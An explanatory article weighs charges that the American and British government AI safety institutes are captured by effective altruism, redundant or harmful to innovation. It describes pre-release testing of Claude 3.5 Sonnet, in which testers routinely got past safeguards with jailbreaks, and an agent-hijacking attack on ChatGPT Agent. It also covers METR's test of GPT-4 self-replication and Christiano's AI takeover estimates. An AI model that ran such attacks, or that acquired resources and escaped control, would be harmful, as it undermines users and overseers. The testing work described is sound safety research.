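# Claims that government AI safety institutes are ideologically captured, redundant or harmful to innovation

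## What the institutes are and what their critics charge

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for evaluating them, usually without any power to regulate. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have since formed similar ones. The institutes mostly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

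Critics who want AI to develop quickly and with little state involvement say the institutes bring the beliefs of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI catastrophe, into government. They also say the institutes repeat the work of older agencies, delay products and prepare the way for requiring permission to release any model. They accuse the American institute of censorship as well.

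Most of the argument concerns the American and British institutes, and both have changed their names. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, with a revised mission, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept its initials.

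### One model, from agreement to feedback

In August 2024 US AISI signed agreements with two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. No law required either company to sign. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute would work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the developers.

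Two months later Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both institutes had tested beforehand. According to US AISI and UK AISI (2024), staff first ran draft tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand to find faults in the set-up that made the model look weaker than it was. They corrected the prompts and the software environment, ran the full tests, then reviewed and wrote up the results. In many tests the model worked as an agent. The testing software sent it a task and a list of tools, the model replied with reasoning and a proposed command, and the software ran that command in a sealed-off environment and returned the output. This repeated until the model finished or reached its step limit.

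The tests covered four areas. In biology, US AISI used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, the model scored well below human experts in every category except reading tables in research papers. With tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings.

The other results appear in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The model solved 32.5% of US AISI's 40 hacking challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. It solved 36% of British tasks at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", against 29%. When asked to improve other machine-learning models, it achieved on average 57% of the best human improvement, against 48%. Both institutes also tested the model's safeguards and routinely got past them with jailbreaks, which are inputs written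 to make a model answer requests it should refuse.

The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release but did not rule on whether the model should be released. They published their technical report on November 19, four weeks after the release, and warned readers in it not to take the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release".

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes in more detail what a developer does with such findings. CAISI's testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. They first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but when they combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, they could take over the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI met OpenAI's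 engineers roughly weekly in the summer of 2025 and produced more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI volunteered for the testing and so has reasons to speak well of it, but its claims are specific, and Anthropic describes a similar exchange over its own jailbreak filters.

### Origins and legal powers

The British institute grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak's government first set up a Frontier AI Taskforce. In November 2023, the new institute took over the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while the job of finding uses for AI in public services stayed with the parent ministry (Markson, *Government AI taskforce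 to become an institute*, 2023).

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, said that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions.

The American institute dates from the same week. President Biden had just signed Executive Order 14110 (2023), on the safe development and use of AI, which gave the Commerce Department several tasks. The department created the institute to help carry them out and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its measurement and standards agency. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), which announced the institute, gave it three jobs: help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models,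 develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide environments for researchers to test models.

Neither body has since gained the power to compel developers to do anything. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the American agreements as voluntary. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements in May 2026. Under the terms summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements*, developers may hand over versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Companies can also choose not to share a model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not give UK AISI its model Claude Mythos 5.1 before launch.

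### Money and staff

UK AISI is by far the larger of the two. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, though The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in all. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

Published budget figures for CAISI, the American body, differ. An Associated Press story, carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), gave $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counted about $15 million for 2026 and put British funding at almost six times that. Both figures are right. Congress appropriated $10 million for fiscal year 2026, and Transformer added half of a $10 million loan, spread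 over 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. At the exchange rate The New York Times used, the British budget of £66 million is about $88 million, nearly nine times the smaller American figure and almost six times the larger.

The loan gives the center weaker support than the appropriation does. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants the center to grow, points out that the loan has a narrower purpose, mainly evaluating models and helping federal agencies adopt AI securely. IFP estimates that the center would need $84 million a year to do all the work set out for it in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

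Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, which suggests CAISI has about 30 people. At that size, a few departures matter. The AP reported that CAISI had no permanent director in November 2026, and according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration was planning to move out three of CAISI's senior officials.

### Effective altruism and the innovation-side critics

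Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Many of its members and funders prioritize catastrophic risk from AI. Part of the reason is longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. If humanity survives, most of the people who will ever live have probably not been born yet, so on this view even a small reduction in the chance of extinction matters a great deal.

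These beliefs are less closely linked than polemicists suggest. Many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare. Someone can worry about an AI disaster in the next decade because it would kill people alive now, without holding any theory about future generations. Critics tend to call everyone who holds any of these beliefs a "doomer", which makes it hard to tell which group is supposed to have captured which institution.

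The most relevant critics here object mainly that the institutes may slow AI development or increase state control over it. They include technology investors, free-market think tanks, Republican legislators and Trump administration officials. None of these groups is uniformly hostile. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, co-led the 2024 request for the American institute's first $10 million. *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024) lists two other House Republicans among the signatories and two Republican senators behind a companion letter. The Trump administration asked Congress for $27 million for the center in fiscal 2027.

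### Five charges and how to test them

A public body is ideologically captured when people who share a doctrine control its staffing and priorities, so that its work follows the doctrine instead of its mandate. An accusation of capture can conflate three separate claims: that staff share a view, that they were chosen for that view over better-qualified people, and that the body's work departs from its mandate because of it.

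Shared views are the easiest evidence of capture to document, from careers, grants and public statements, but they are also the weakest. Almost everyone at a road safety agency presumably thinks that road deaths are a serious problem. To show that selection was biased, a critic has to know who else was available and why they weren't chosen. This is harder because pay also affects who takes the jobs. UK AISI's staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. A job on those terms will attract people who think the risks are grave, even if recruiters never ask about their beliefs.

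The charge of ideological capture would be serious if the institutes had departed from their mandates, which can be checked against their founding documents. The British ministry listed four early priorities: misuse by criminals and weapon-makers, harms to society such as bias and disinformation, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control over AI systems. A researcher at UK AISI who studies whether models deceive their operators is therefore doing what ministers asked for, even if effective altruists like the topic. Critics can reasonably reply that believers may have helped to write the mandate, so work that matches it could still reflect their ideology. A
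 better test is whether the work changed to follow new instructions after elected officials with other priorities took over, in Britain in 2024 and in America in 2025, since that would show that the ideology was not in control.

Regulatory capture is a different complaint. It means that firms control a public body that deals with them and use it to their own advantage. Some of the critics quoted by the AP fear something close to this, that closer ties to the White House could lead the center to mute its findings in deference to the industry. Evidence that a company influenced a test would support their complaint but not the one about effective altruism.

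Critics who say the institutes duplicate work done elsewhere can point to the Claude test. US AISI drew on public material in all four areas, so anyone with access to the model could have run much of the same battery. IFP, which favours a bigger center, concedes that industry "already excels" at general capability evaluations. Transformer reports that the published safety documents for three 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

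Defenders of the institutes argue that companies should not be the only ones evaluating their own models, and that some tests need secret knowledge about weapons that only governments hold. To show that the institutes are redundant, a critic would therefore need to name another body that has the access, expertise and legal authority and already produces the same findings for the same users, not just one that works on the same subjects. The institutes' discovery of flaws that everyone else had missed, such as the two in ChatGPT Agent, is evidence against redundancy.

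To show that an institute delayed a release, a critic needs a release date that moved and a reason to believe that the institute's testing moved it. A hold ordered by another part of government counts only if the institute's findings prompted it. The cases above are mildly reassuring, because the Claude tests had to fit into a limited period before launch and CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent after OpenAI had released it. But they don't show whether either company would have launched sooner without any testing. Testing can also burden a developer without delaying a release. OpenAI's engineers built special configurations for the British testers, and such work would burden a small company more. Critics would also have to weigh any proven delay against whatever the developer fixed in the meantime.

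**Drift into licensing.** Licensing means that nobody may develop or release a model without government permission. Neither institute has that power, so the charge is a prediction, though the founding texts give it some support. The same British paper that disclaims regulation also promises "technical tools for governance and regulation". A law or order that made passing a test a condition of release would confirm the prediction, as would a nominally voluntary scheme that punished companies for refusing. The prediction looks a little less likely each time a company declines a test without penalty.

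One proposal in between is the draft Great American AI Act, which, as Transformer describes it, would have CAISI license the auditors who examine frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's advice. This is far short of licensing models, though critics who worry about drift will reasonably ask whether later amendments would go further.

**Censorship.** Critics charge that government testers at the American institute pushed companies to make their models suppress or slant lawful speech. The charge has some basis in the institute's founding announcement and its safeguard tests. The announcement included standards for authenticating AI-generated content, which touch on what people may believe online. The tests score a model on whether it refuses harmful requests, and NIST acknowledged in its summary of the Claude results that what counts as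 harmful "is often subjective".

The charge of ideological capture would be supported by a guideline, test question or message in which the institute asked for lawful political expression to be blocked, especially if a model then changed. Tests confined to hacking, pathogens and chemical weapons would be evidence against it. Outsiders can check this only if they can see the tests, which has become harder since the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models in June 2026, as Transformer reports.

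## The 2023 dispute over research grants and the RAND Corporation

The first dispute over the American institute was about research grants. On December 14, 2023, six weeks after the Commerce Department announced the institute, six leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about plans to pay outside organizations for AI safety research. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023), from Valerie Foushee's office, lists three Republicans (Frank Lucas, the committee's chairman, Mike Collins and Jay Obernolte) and three Democrats (Zoe Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Foushee).

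Two days later Politico reported that researchers at the RAND Corporation, a large policy think tank, had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI, and that RAND had taken millions of dollars from a funder close to effective altruism. By the end of the month DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) had merged the two stories into one about effective altruists steering the institute, a broader complaint than the six legislators had made.

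### What the committee objected to

Part of the complaint was that NIST meant to make awards through the institute but had announced no competition for them. An open competition lets any qualified laboratory apply and leaves a record of why the winner was chosen. Without one, Congress would find it hard to tell whether NIST had chosen a grantee on merit or because its staff already knew the people. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* reported that the six lawmakers asked for a briefing on the grant process and the likely use of the money.

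They also doubted the quality of the research NIST would be funding. They wrote that findings "within the community are often self-referential" and had not improved through criticism from subject experts, and that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. In a passage that DailyAI quotes, the six accused organizations of pointing to "speculative benefits or risks" without evidence, hiding behind secrecy, and producing work that nobody could reproduce. Some evaluations, they said, lacked construct validity, meaning that they didn't measure what they were supposed to. The six thought developing good tests for successive generations of models could take years, and they didn't want NIST to rush.

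The letter does not mention effective altruism, and it names RAND only in a footnote, where the six cited one of its reports as an example of research without peer review. They also cited technical critics of the field's methods and scholars who study the harms AI causes today. Those scholars often favor stricter regulation, so the letter is awkward to cite in support of less regulation. Its complaint about speculative "benefits or risks" also applies to companies that make speculative promises about their next models.

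The signers also did not want to abolish the institute. Ten weeks later, Lofgren joined Stevens and Obernolte in their request for its first $10 million, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens. In September 2024, the committee approved a bill to establish a center for AI safety research and evaluation, Tech Policy Press reported.

The committee had reason to worry about the quality of unreviewed reports and what NIST would build on them, because the caveats in such reports tend to get lost. The RAND report in the footnote, for example, examined whether chatbots could help someone plan a biological attack. Its abstract, which Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat* reproduces, calls the findings preliminary and leaves the practical effect of the chatbots' "concerning text" to future research. But DailyAI summarized the report as concluding that language models could assist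 in planning and carrying out an attack.

RAND then ran an experiment on the question. According to Walsh (2024), outside evaluators scored the written responses of people with and without access to a chatbot. The difference was not statistically significant, and OpenAI found no significant difference in a similar experiment. In one of the two experiments, that finding depended on a statistical correction, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. The committee was probably right that the early evidence was thin. Still, RAND tested its own worry and published a result that did little to support it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its researchers simply produced whatever an alarmed donor wanted.

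### The money behind RAND

The donor was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023, according to VentureBeat's December 2023 summary of Politico's report.

The funder's records confirm this. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* lists $5.5 million in April 2023, which RAND used to start a technology policy training program and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists another $10.5 million that October, for a total of $16 million. Open Philanthropy also recommended a $14 million gift for biosecurity, so totals vary with which grants a reporter counts. Funding continued after the controversy,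 and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists $2.5 million more in May 2025, partly for a new center on China.

All four gifts were for RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. The funder was therefore relying on Matheny's judgment rather than ordering particular findings. A critic can fairly say that a funder who picks the right person does not need to give instructions.

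Critics think such money carries a doctrine into government in roughly the following way. A donor who fears an AI catastrophe funds a think tank, which hires people with similar fears and trains more of them. Some take temporary government jobs. When officials need a policy drafted quickly, they turn to people they know at the think tank. The policy then creates a program that needs outside research, and the think tank gets the grant. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or taking orders from the donor. If RAND had helped write NIST's instructions and then won money to carry them out, it would have had a clear conflict of interest.

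Matheny had described part of this strategy himself in a 2017 talk to effective altruists. According to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, he said there was "low-hanging fruit within government positions that we should be picking as effective altruists". He said even fairly junior officials could have great influence, and that contractors and think tank experts could exert it from outside government. A former Defense Department official, whom Fox News did not name, claimed that Matheny had since acted on every part of the plan. RAND's spokesperson replied that Matheny wants a wide range of views in policymaking and encourages talented young people to enter public service. The spokesperson also said existential threat is "not the lens" through which RAND looks at AI.

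The talk is good evidence that Matheny wanted effective altruists in government, but not that he got unqualified ones hired or that they put the movement's aims ahead of their agencies' instructions.

### Who wrote the executive order?

RAND's involvement in the order is documented, but its extent is disputed. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny about it in September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Citing Politico, Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped with it. Cruz also wrote that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which told NIST to develop safety standards and required developers of certain powerful models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government.

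Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to Congress that September. But officials had presumably settled much of the order by the time Alstott testified, less than six weeks before Biden signed it, so the overlap could mean either that the White House followed RAND or that RAND endorsed what the White House already planned.

Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND center that Open Philanthropy helped fund, told VentureBeat that the order's rules on securing model weights (the files that contain a trained model) had appeared in companies' voluntary commitments to the White House months before his team published its report on the subject. He said neither he nor his center had worked on the order.

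RAND told Fox News in 2025 that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that its researchers gave "technical expertise and analysis" at policymakers' request. This is consistent with Matheny's earlier acknowledgment if his staff did the work. RAND had earlier said it contributed initial recommendations for some provisions, which is harder to reconcile with "substantial" drafts.

Nevo's broader defense was that advising policymakers "is literally what we do". The House Science Committee had called Matheny as a witness in June 2023 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Nevo also argued that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably met some. That explains the connections between the people involved without assuming a plot. But it also supports part of the critics' case,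 because officials who needed advice in 2023 had to choose from a small pool of experts, much of it funded by one donor.

### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

In October 2023, two months before the RAND story, Politico had reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the positions of a network of AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies. Some of the money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places AI staff in agencies and think tanks, including RAND. Matheny sat on Horizon's board.

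Cruz took up the charge in a July 2024 letter to the Commerce Secretary (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He noted that the executive order gave agencies more than 100 tasks, and that the White House reported hiring only 150 people for AI roles yet finishing every task due within 180 days. He suspected that outsiders had done some of the work under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets universities and nonprofits lend employees to the government. The lender can keep paying their salaries, and agencies do not have to report the loans to the federal personnel office. Citing the New York Post, he wrote that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce departments.

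One such loan is documented, but it was to the White House rather than the institute. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny used the law while serving as a White House official in 2021 and 2022 to bring in Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Matheny had founded the center, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all its funding.

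Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers paid for his government work. The donor had funded the center he came from. Buchanan said he followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner criticized the arrangement but acknowledged that such ties don't prove a donor dictated anyone's views, since donors often choose people who already agree with them.

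Cruz concluded that "large AI technology companies" were using the fellows to advance an anti-competitive agenda, which is an accusation of regulatory rather than ideological capture. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, though it did have close ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first funding round, and Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, was married to Anthropic's president. Matheny served on the trust that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. These are ordinary conflicts of interest, and officials taking advice from RAND ought to have known about them, regardless of what anyone involved believed about human extinction. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

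David Sacks, the Trump White House's AI adviser, made a wider charge against Open Philanthropy, calling its grants "propaganda money" and pointing to polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many ways that the gap is very weak evidence about philanthropy's influence. In response, Open Philanthropy told Fortune (2025) that it believes technology has "drastically improved human well-being" and that it supports nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realize its "huge potential upsides".

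None of this shows that a funded fellow decided anything at the institute. Cruz asked the Commerce Department for the name, duties and written agreement of every outsider on loan to it, which is the right evidence to ask for. Three months after the House letter, there was a dispute over Paul Christiano's appointment, but the institute had hired him itself.

### What became of the grant

The alleged grant to RAND is the weakest part of the critics' argument, because it is not established that NIST ever made one. DailyAI wrote that the institute had reportedly engaged two outside groups, which NIST would not name, and presented RAND as possibly one of them. Cruz had every reason to mention a NIST award in his letter to RAND nine months later, but the two federal contracts he cited as evidence both came from the Department of Homeland Security, for research on misinformation.

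Budget cuts may have halted the plan. In written answers to the committee after a May 2024 hearing, NIST (2024) said that Congress had cut its research account by $33 million. It proposed to take $12.3 million of that from grants and similar awards, mostly from money it had not yet awarded. An unannounced award from the previous December would have been easy to drop. But NIST also said it had tried to protect fields that Congress had prioritized, including emerging technologies. When Foushee asked which grants it had cut, NIST named only a forensic science center.

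In a brief public reply to the House letter, NIST spokesperson Jennifer Huergo said the agency would "respond through the appropriate channels", according to a WIRED report that AIPressRoom reposted. On December 19, five days after the letter, NIST asked outside experts and companies for advice on evaluating AI models. Federal agencies rarely prepare such a request in five days, so NIST had probably planned it before the letter arrived.

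The committee does not seem to have pressed the point very hard. Lucas sent NIST seven written questions after the 2024 hearing. In the two about the institute, he asked why it needed $50 million and why it had taken so long to publish its strategy. He did not ask about RAND or the outside awards.

In September 2024, NIST announced a $6 million award to Carnegie Mellon University for a joint research center on AI evaluation. According to the university, the money came through NIST's Measurement Science and Engineering Research Grant Program. A public award to a major research university through a named grant program is much closer to what the six had asked for, though there is no evidence that their letter led to it.

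## The 2024 appointment of Paul Christiano

In March 2024, VentureBeat reported an "internal crisis" at NIST. Its sources said staff members and scientists had threatened to resign because Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was about to give a senior job at US AISI to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher with ties to effective altruism and longtermism. Employees feared these ties would compromise the institute's objectivity.

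Raimondo went ahead with the appointment on April 16, naming Christiano head of AI safety and filling four other senior posts. According to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he would design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that bear on national security, and advise on reducing the risks. Few jobs at the institute offered more influence over what it measured, so if effective altruists did capture it, the effects ought to be visible in this work.

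### The evidence for a staff revolt

VentureBeat relied on "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation," whom it didn't name. It didn't say whether they worked at NIST or how many employees had threatened to leave. Only one of the sources claimed that NIST had rushed the hiring and kept it quiet. VentureBeat asked Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, for comment, but published before hearing back from any of them.

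No other outlet seems to have confirmed the threats independently, and there is no public record of anyone resigning over the appointment. The story could still be true, since people who threaten to quit often stay, and a scientist who did leave might not have told a reporter why. VentureBeat also reported the appointment correctly more than a month before the official announcement, so at least one of its sources was well informed. The story is decent evidence that some people in or near NIST disliked the choice, though it gives little indication of how many.

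NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, publicly welcomed all five appointees and said they would help establish the "measurement science" behind safe AI. Agency heads rarely criticize a cabinet secretary's choices in public, so her statement is weak evidence of how NIST's laboratory staff felt.

### Christiano's qualifications

Christiano has a mathematics degree from MIT and a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), he worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led research there on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

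Christiano is best known for his part in developing reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. They then adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the second. OpenAI used this method to turn a system that only continued text into ChatGPT, and other companies adopted it. Christiano therefore helped make chatbots useful enough to sell, which makes it harder to present him as an enemy of AI development.

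After leaving OpenAI, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and started a group there to test other organizations' models for dangerous abilities. The group later became independent as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). In its best-known early test, in early 2023, it examined whether GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, could copy itself to new computers and acquire money and computing power without human help. It found that GPT-4 could not do so effectively, and OpenAI published the finding with the model. Christiano had therefore already set up an organization that did roughly what Raimondo wanted the institute to do.

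Divyansh Kaushik, who worked on emerging technologies and national security at the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, defended the appointment. He told VentureBeat that President Biden's executive order had given NIST specific tasks, including some on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for them.

Kaushik was right that Christiano knew how to test what a model can do, but he overstated Christiano's expertise in weapons. Nothing in Christiano's record suggests expertise in pathogens or nuclear materials, so the institute would need other people to judge whether a model's answer about a virus was dangerous. It partly met this need in November 2024 by setting up a task force with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, among others.

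### His estimates of the risk

When Raimondo announced the appointment, some of the press reduced Christiano's views to one number. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that people had called him a "former AI doomer" and quoted his mention of a "50/50 chance of doom" on a podcast the year before. He did say this, but he had also noticed people misinterpreting his podcast figures, and in April 2023 he published a longer list to clear up the confusion. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* charts the main figures.

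| Outcome | His estimate |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter AI that they build later does | 7% |
| AI takeover of either kind | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, from any cause | 20% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

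He defined powerful AI as AI that makes human labor obsolete. The outcomes overlap, so adding up the rows would count some twice. The 46% combines 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death from other causes (such as a more destructive war), and 15% for everything else (such as a permanent dystopia that humans bring on themselves).

The podcast figure is close to this last, broadest estimate. A reader who took "doom" to mean that AI kills nearly everyone would have overestimated Christiano's figure for most people dying in a takeover, which was 11%, by a factor of more than four.

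Christiano asked readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures" and said that his answer to the same question could be 33% one day and 66% another. Only the 15% had much to do with his own research, and he advised against deferring even to that. In the discussion that followed, he wrote that he had "very little idea about how real a problem takeover will be". But he thought the risk from human-built systems would rise to about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it.

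Christiano's estimate of a 22% chance of AI takeover made him something of an optimist among AI safety researchers. One commenter on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), who had followed the field since about 2010, recalled him as the leading advocate of the view that alignment was achievable, while Eliezer Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic. Most people outside the field, though, would find this an extraordinary belief for a government official, and critics were entitled to ask how it would affect his work.

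His more recent estimates put the danger much sooner. In September 2026, his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years (Christiano, 2026). Two months later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

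The headline of Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) again turned a loose remark into a firmer number. Christiano's earlier estimate of 4% is already nearer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms, so he need not have more than doubled it in two months. He may well have raised it somewhat, since he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

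### Objectivity, haste and conflicts of interest

The worry about objectivity is stronger if it rests on how AI is tested rather than on guilt by association. NIST's reputation depends on measurements that rival parties accept, and Kaushik described its usual work as "methodical measurement research that is highly grounded". There is no comparable standard for how dangerous a chatbot is, so testers have to decide which abilities to look for, how hard to try to draw them out and what score should cause concern.

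US AISI's staff corrected faults in the set-up when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet that fall, which is good practice. But even an honest tester may keep correcting faults until the model succeeds if they expect to find danger, or stop sooner if they expect none.

Kaushik praised Christiano but said he understood why NIST's scientists would be apprehensive, and he called the evaluation of "hypothetical risks from general purpose models" uncharted territory. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it drove out the agency's "superstar scientists" and would weigh that loss in her decision. He wanted the institute to build on NIST's strengths instead of remaking its mission.

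The published results give some reassurance about bias, because someone trying to alarm Congress would not have chosen to report that Claude scored modestly in hacking and, without tools, in biology. They don't rule out bias in the choice of what to test, which is harder to detect than bias in a score.

Kaushik was less sympathetic to the complaint about haste. He wrote on X that a quick hire "should be celebrated not frowned upon" and that the order's deadlines required it. Biden had given NIST 270 days to produce its main guidelines, and less than five months remained when VentureBeat's story appeared. A short search was therefore reasonable, but the deadlines don't explain why, if the source was right, people learned of the choice only on the day of the story.

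VentureBeat described the post as non-political, so its holder would not normally leave with the president. His NIST staff page, *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, lists him as a federal employee, so he was not an outsider on loan of the kind Senator Cruz had complained about. But when a cabinet secretary personally picks someone for a permanent technical job, it is fair to ask who else was considered. The Commerce Department said only that it selected people "who are the best in their fields".

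The possible conflicts of interest were more ordinary. Christiano would be testing the models of OpenAI, his former employer. He had left about three years earlier, and federal ethics rules usually treat a former employer as a conflict for only one year. In 2026, he told a reader who asked that he had owned no OpenAI equity when he joined NIST.

Christiano also confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which he had not discussed publicly before. The agreement barred former employees from disparaging the company. According to the reader, it also required them to promise for life not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with staff, suppliers and investors, and to keep the agreement's existence secret. Christiano disagreed with the legal and practical analysis behind that description. In May 2024, about a month after his appointment, OpenAI said it would release most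 former employees from the ban on disparagement.

For those first weeks, the official in charge of testing OpenAI's models had apparently promised not to criticize the company. The promise could hardly have stopped him from reporting a test result to his superiors, but it was a conflict of interest worth disclosing. It would also have pushed him toward leniency, whereas critics worried about innovation feared he would be too strict.

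METR was another potential problem, because an official who had started a testing group might be tempted to give it government work. VentureBeat's story did not report that this had happened.

### The rest of the leadership

Christiano's six colleagues had very different backgrounds. Elizabeth Kelly, the director, had advised Biden on economic policy and worked on the executive order. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, was a longtime NIST scientist who had led work on the agency's framework for managing AI risks. Raimondo had appointed both in February.

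Mara Campbell, the acting chief operating officer, came from another part of the Commerce Department, where she had managed operations for 300 staff in six regional offices. Mark Latonero, who took charge of international work, had been deputy director of the White House's national AI office and had advised the United Nations' human rights office.

Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, is a social anthropologist who spent more than a decade running research programs for defense and intelligence agencies. He has worked on forecasting, which also interests many effective altruists, but this links him only weakly to the movement.

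Rob Reich, the senior adviser, would have been an unlikely choice for a donor trying to take over the institute. He is a political philosopher at Stanford who has written at length about how large-scale philanthropy can conflict with democracy.

Christiano was the only one of the seven leaders with a publicly known link to effective altruism, so the leadership as a whole does not meet the first part of the capture test, a shared doctrine among the people in control. A critic can answer that this count is misleading because Christiano decided how to test a model for bioweapons knowledge, which the chief operating officer does not do. This is fair, and it narrows the charge from capture of the institute to undue influence over its testing.

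The second part of the test is whether Raimondo chose Christiano for his beliefs over someone better qualified. No critic has named a better candidate. NIST had excellent measurement scientists, but very few people anywhere had tested frontier models for dangerous abilities, and many of them worked for the companies that built the models.

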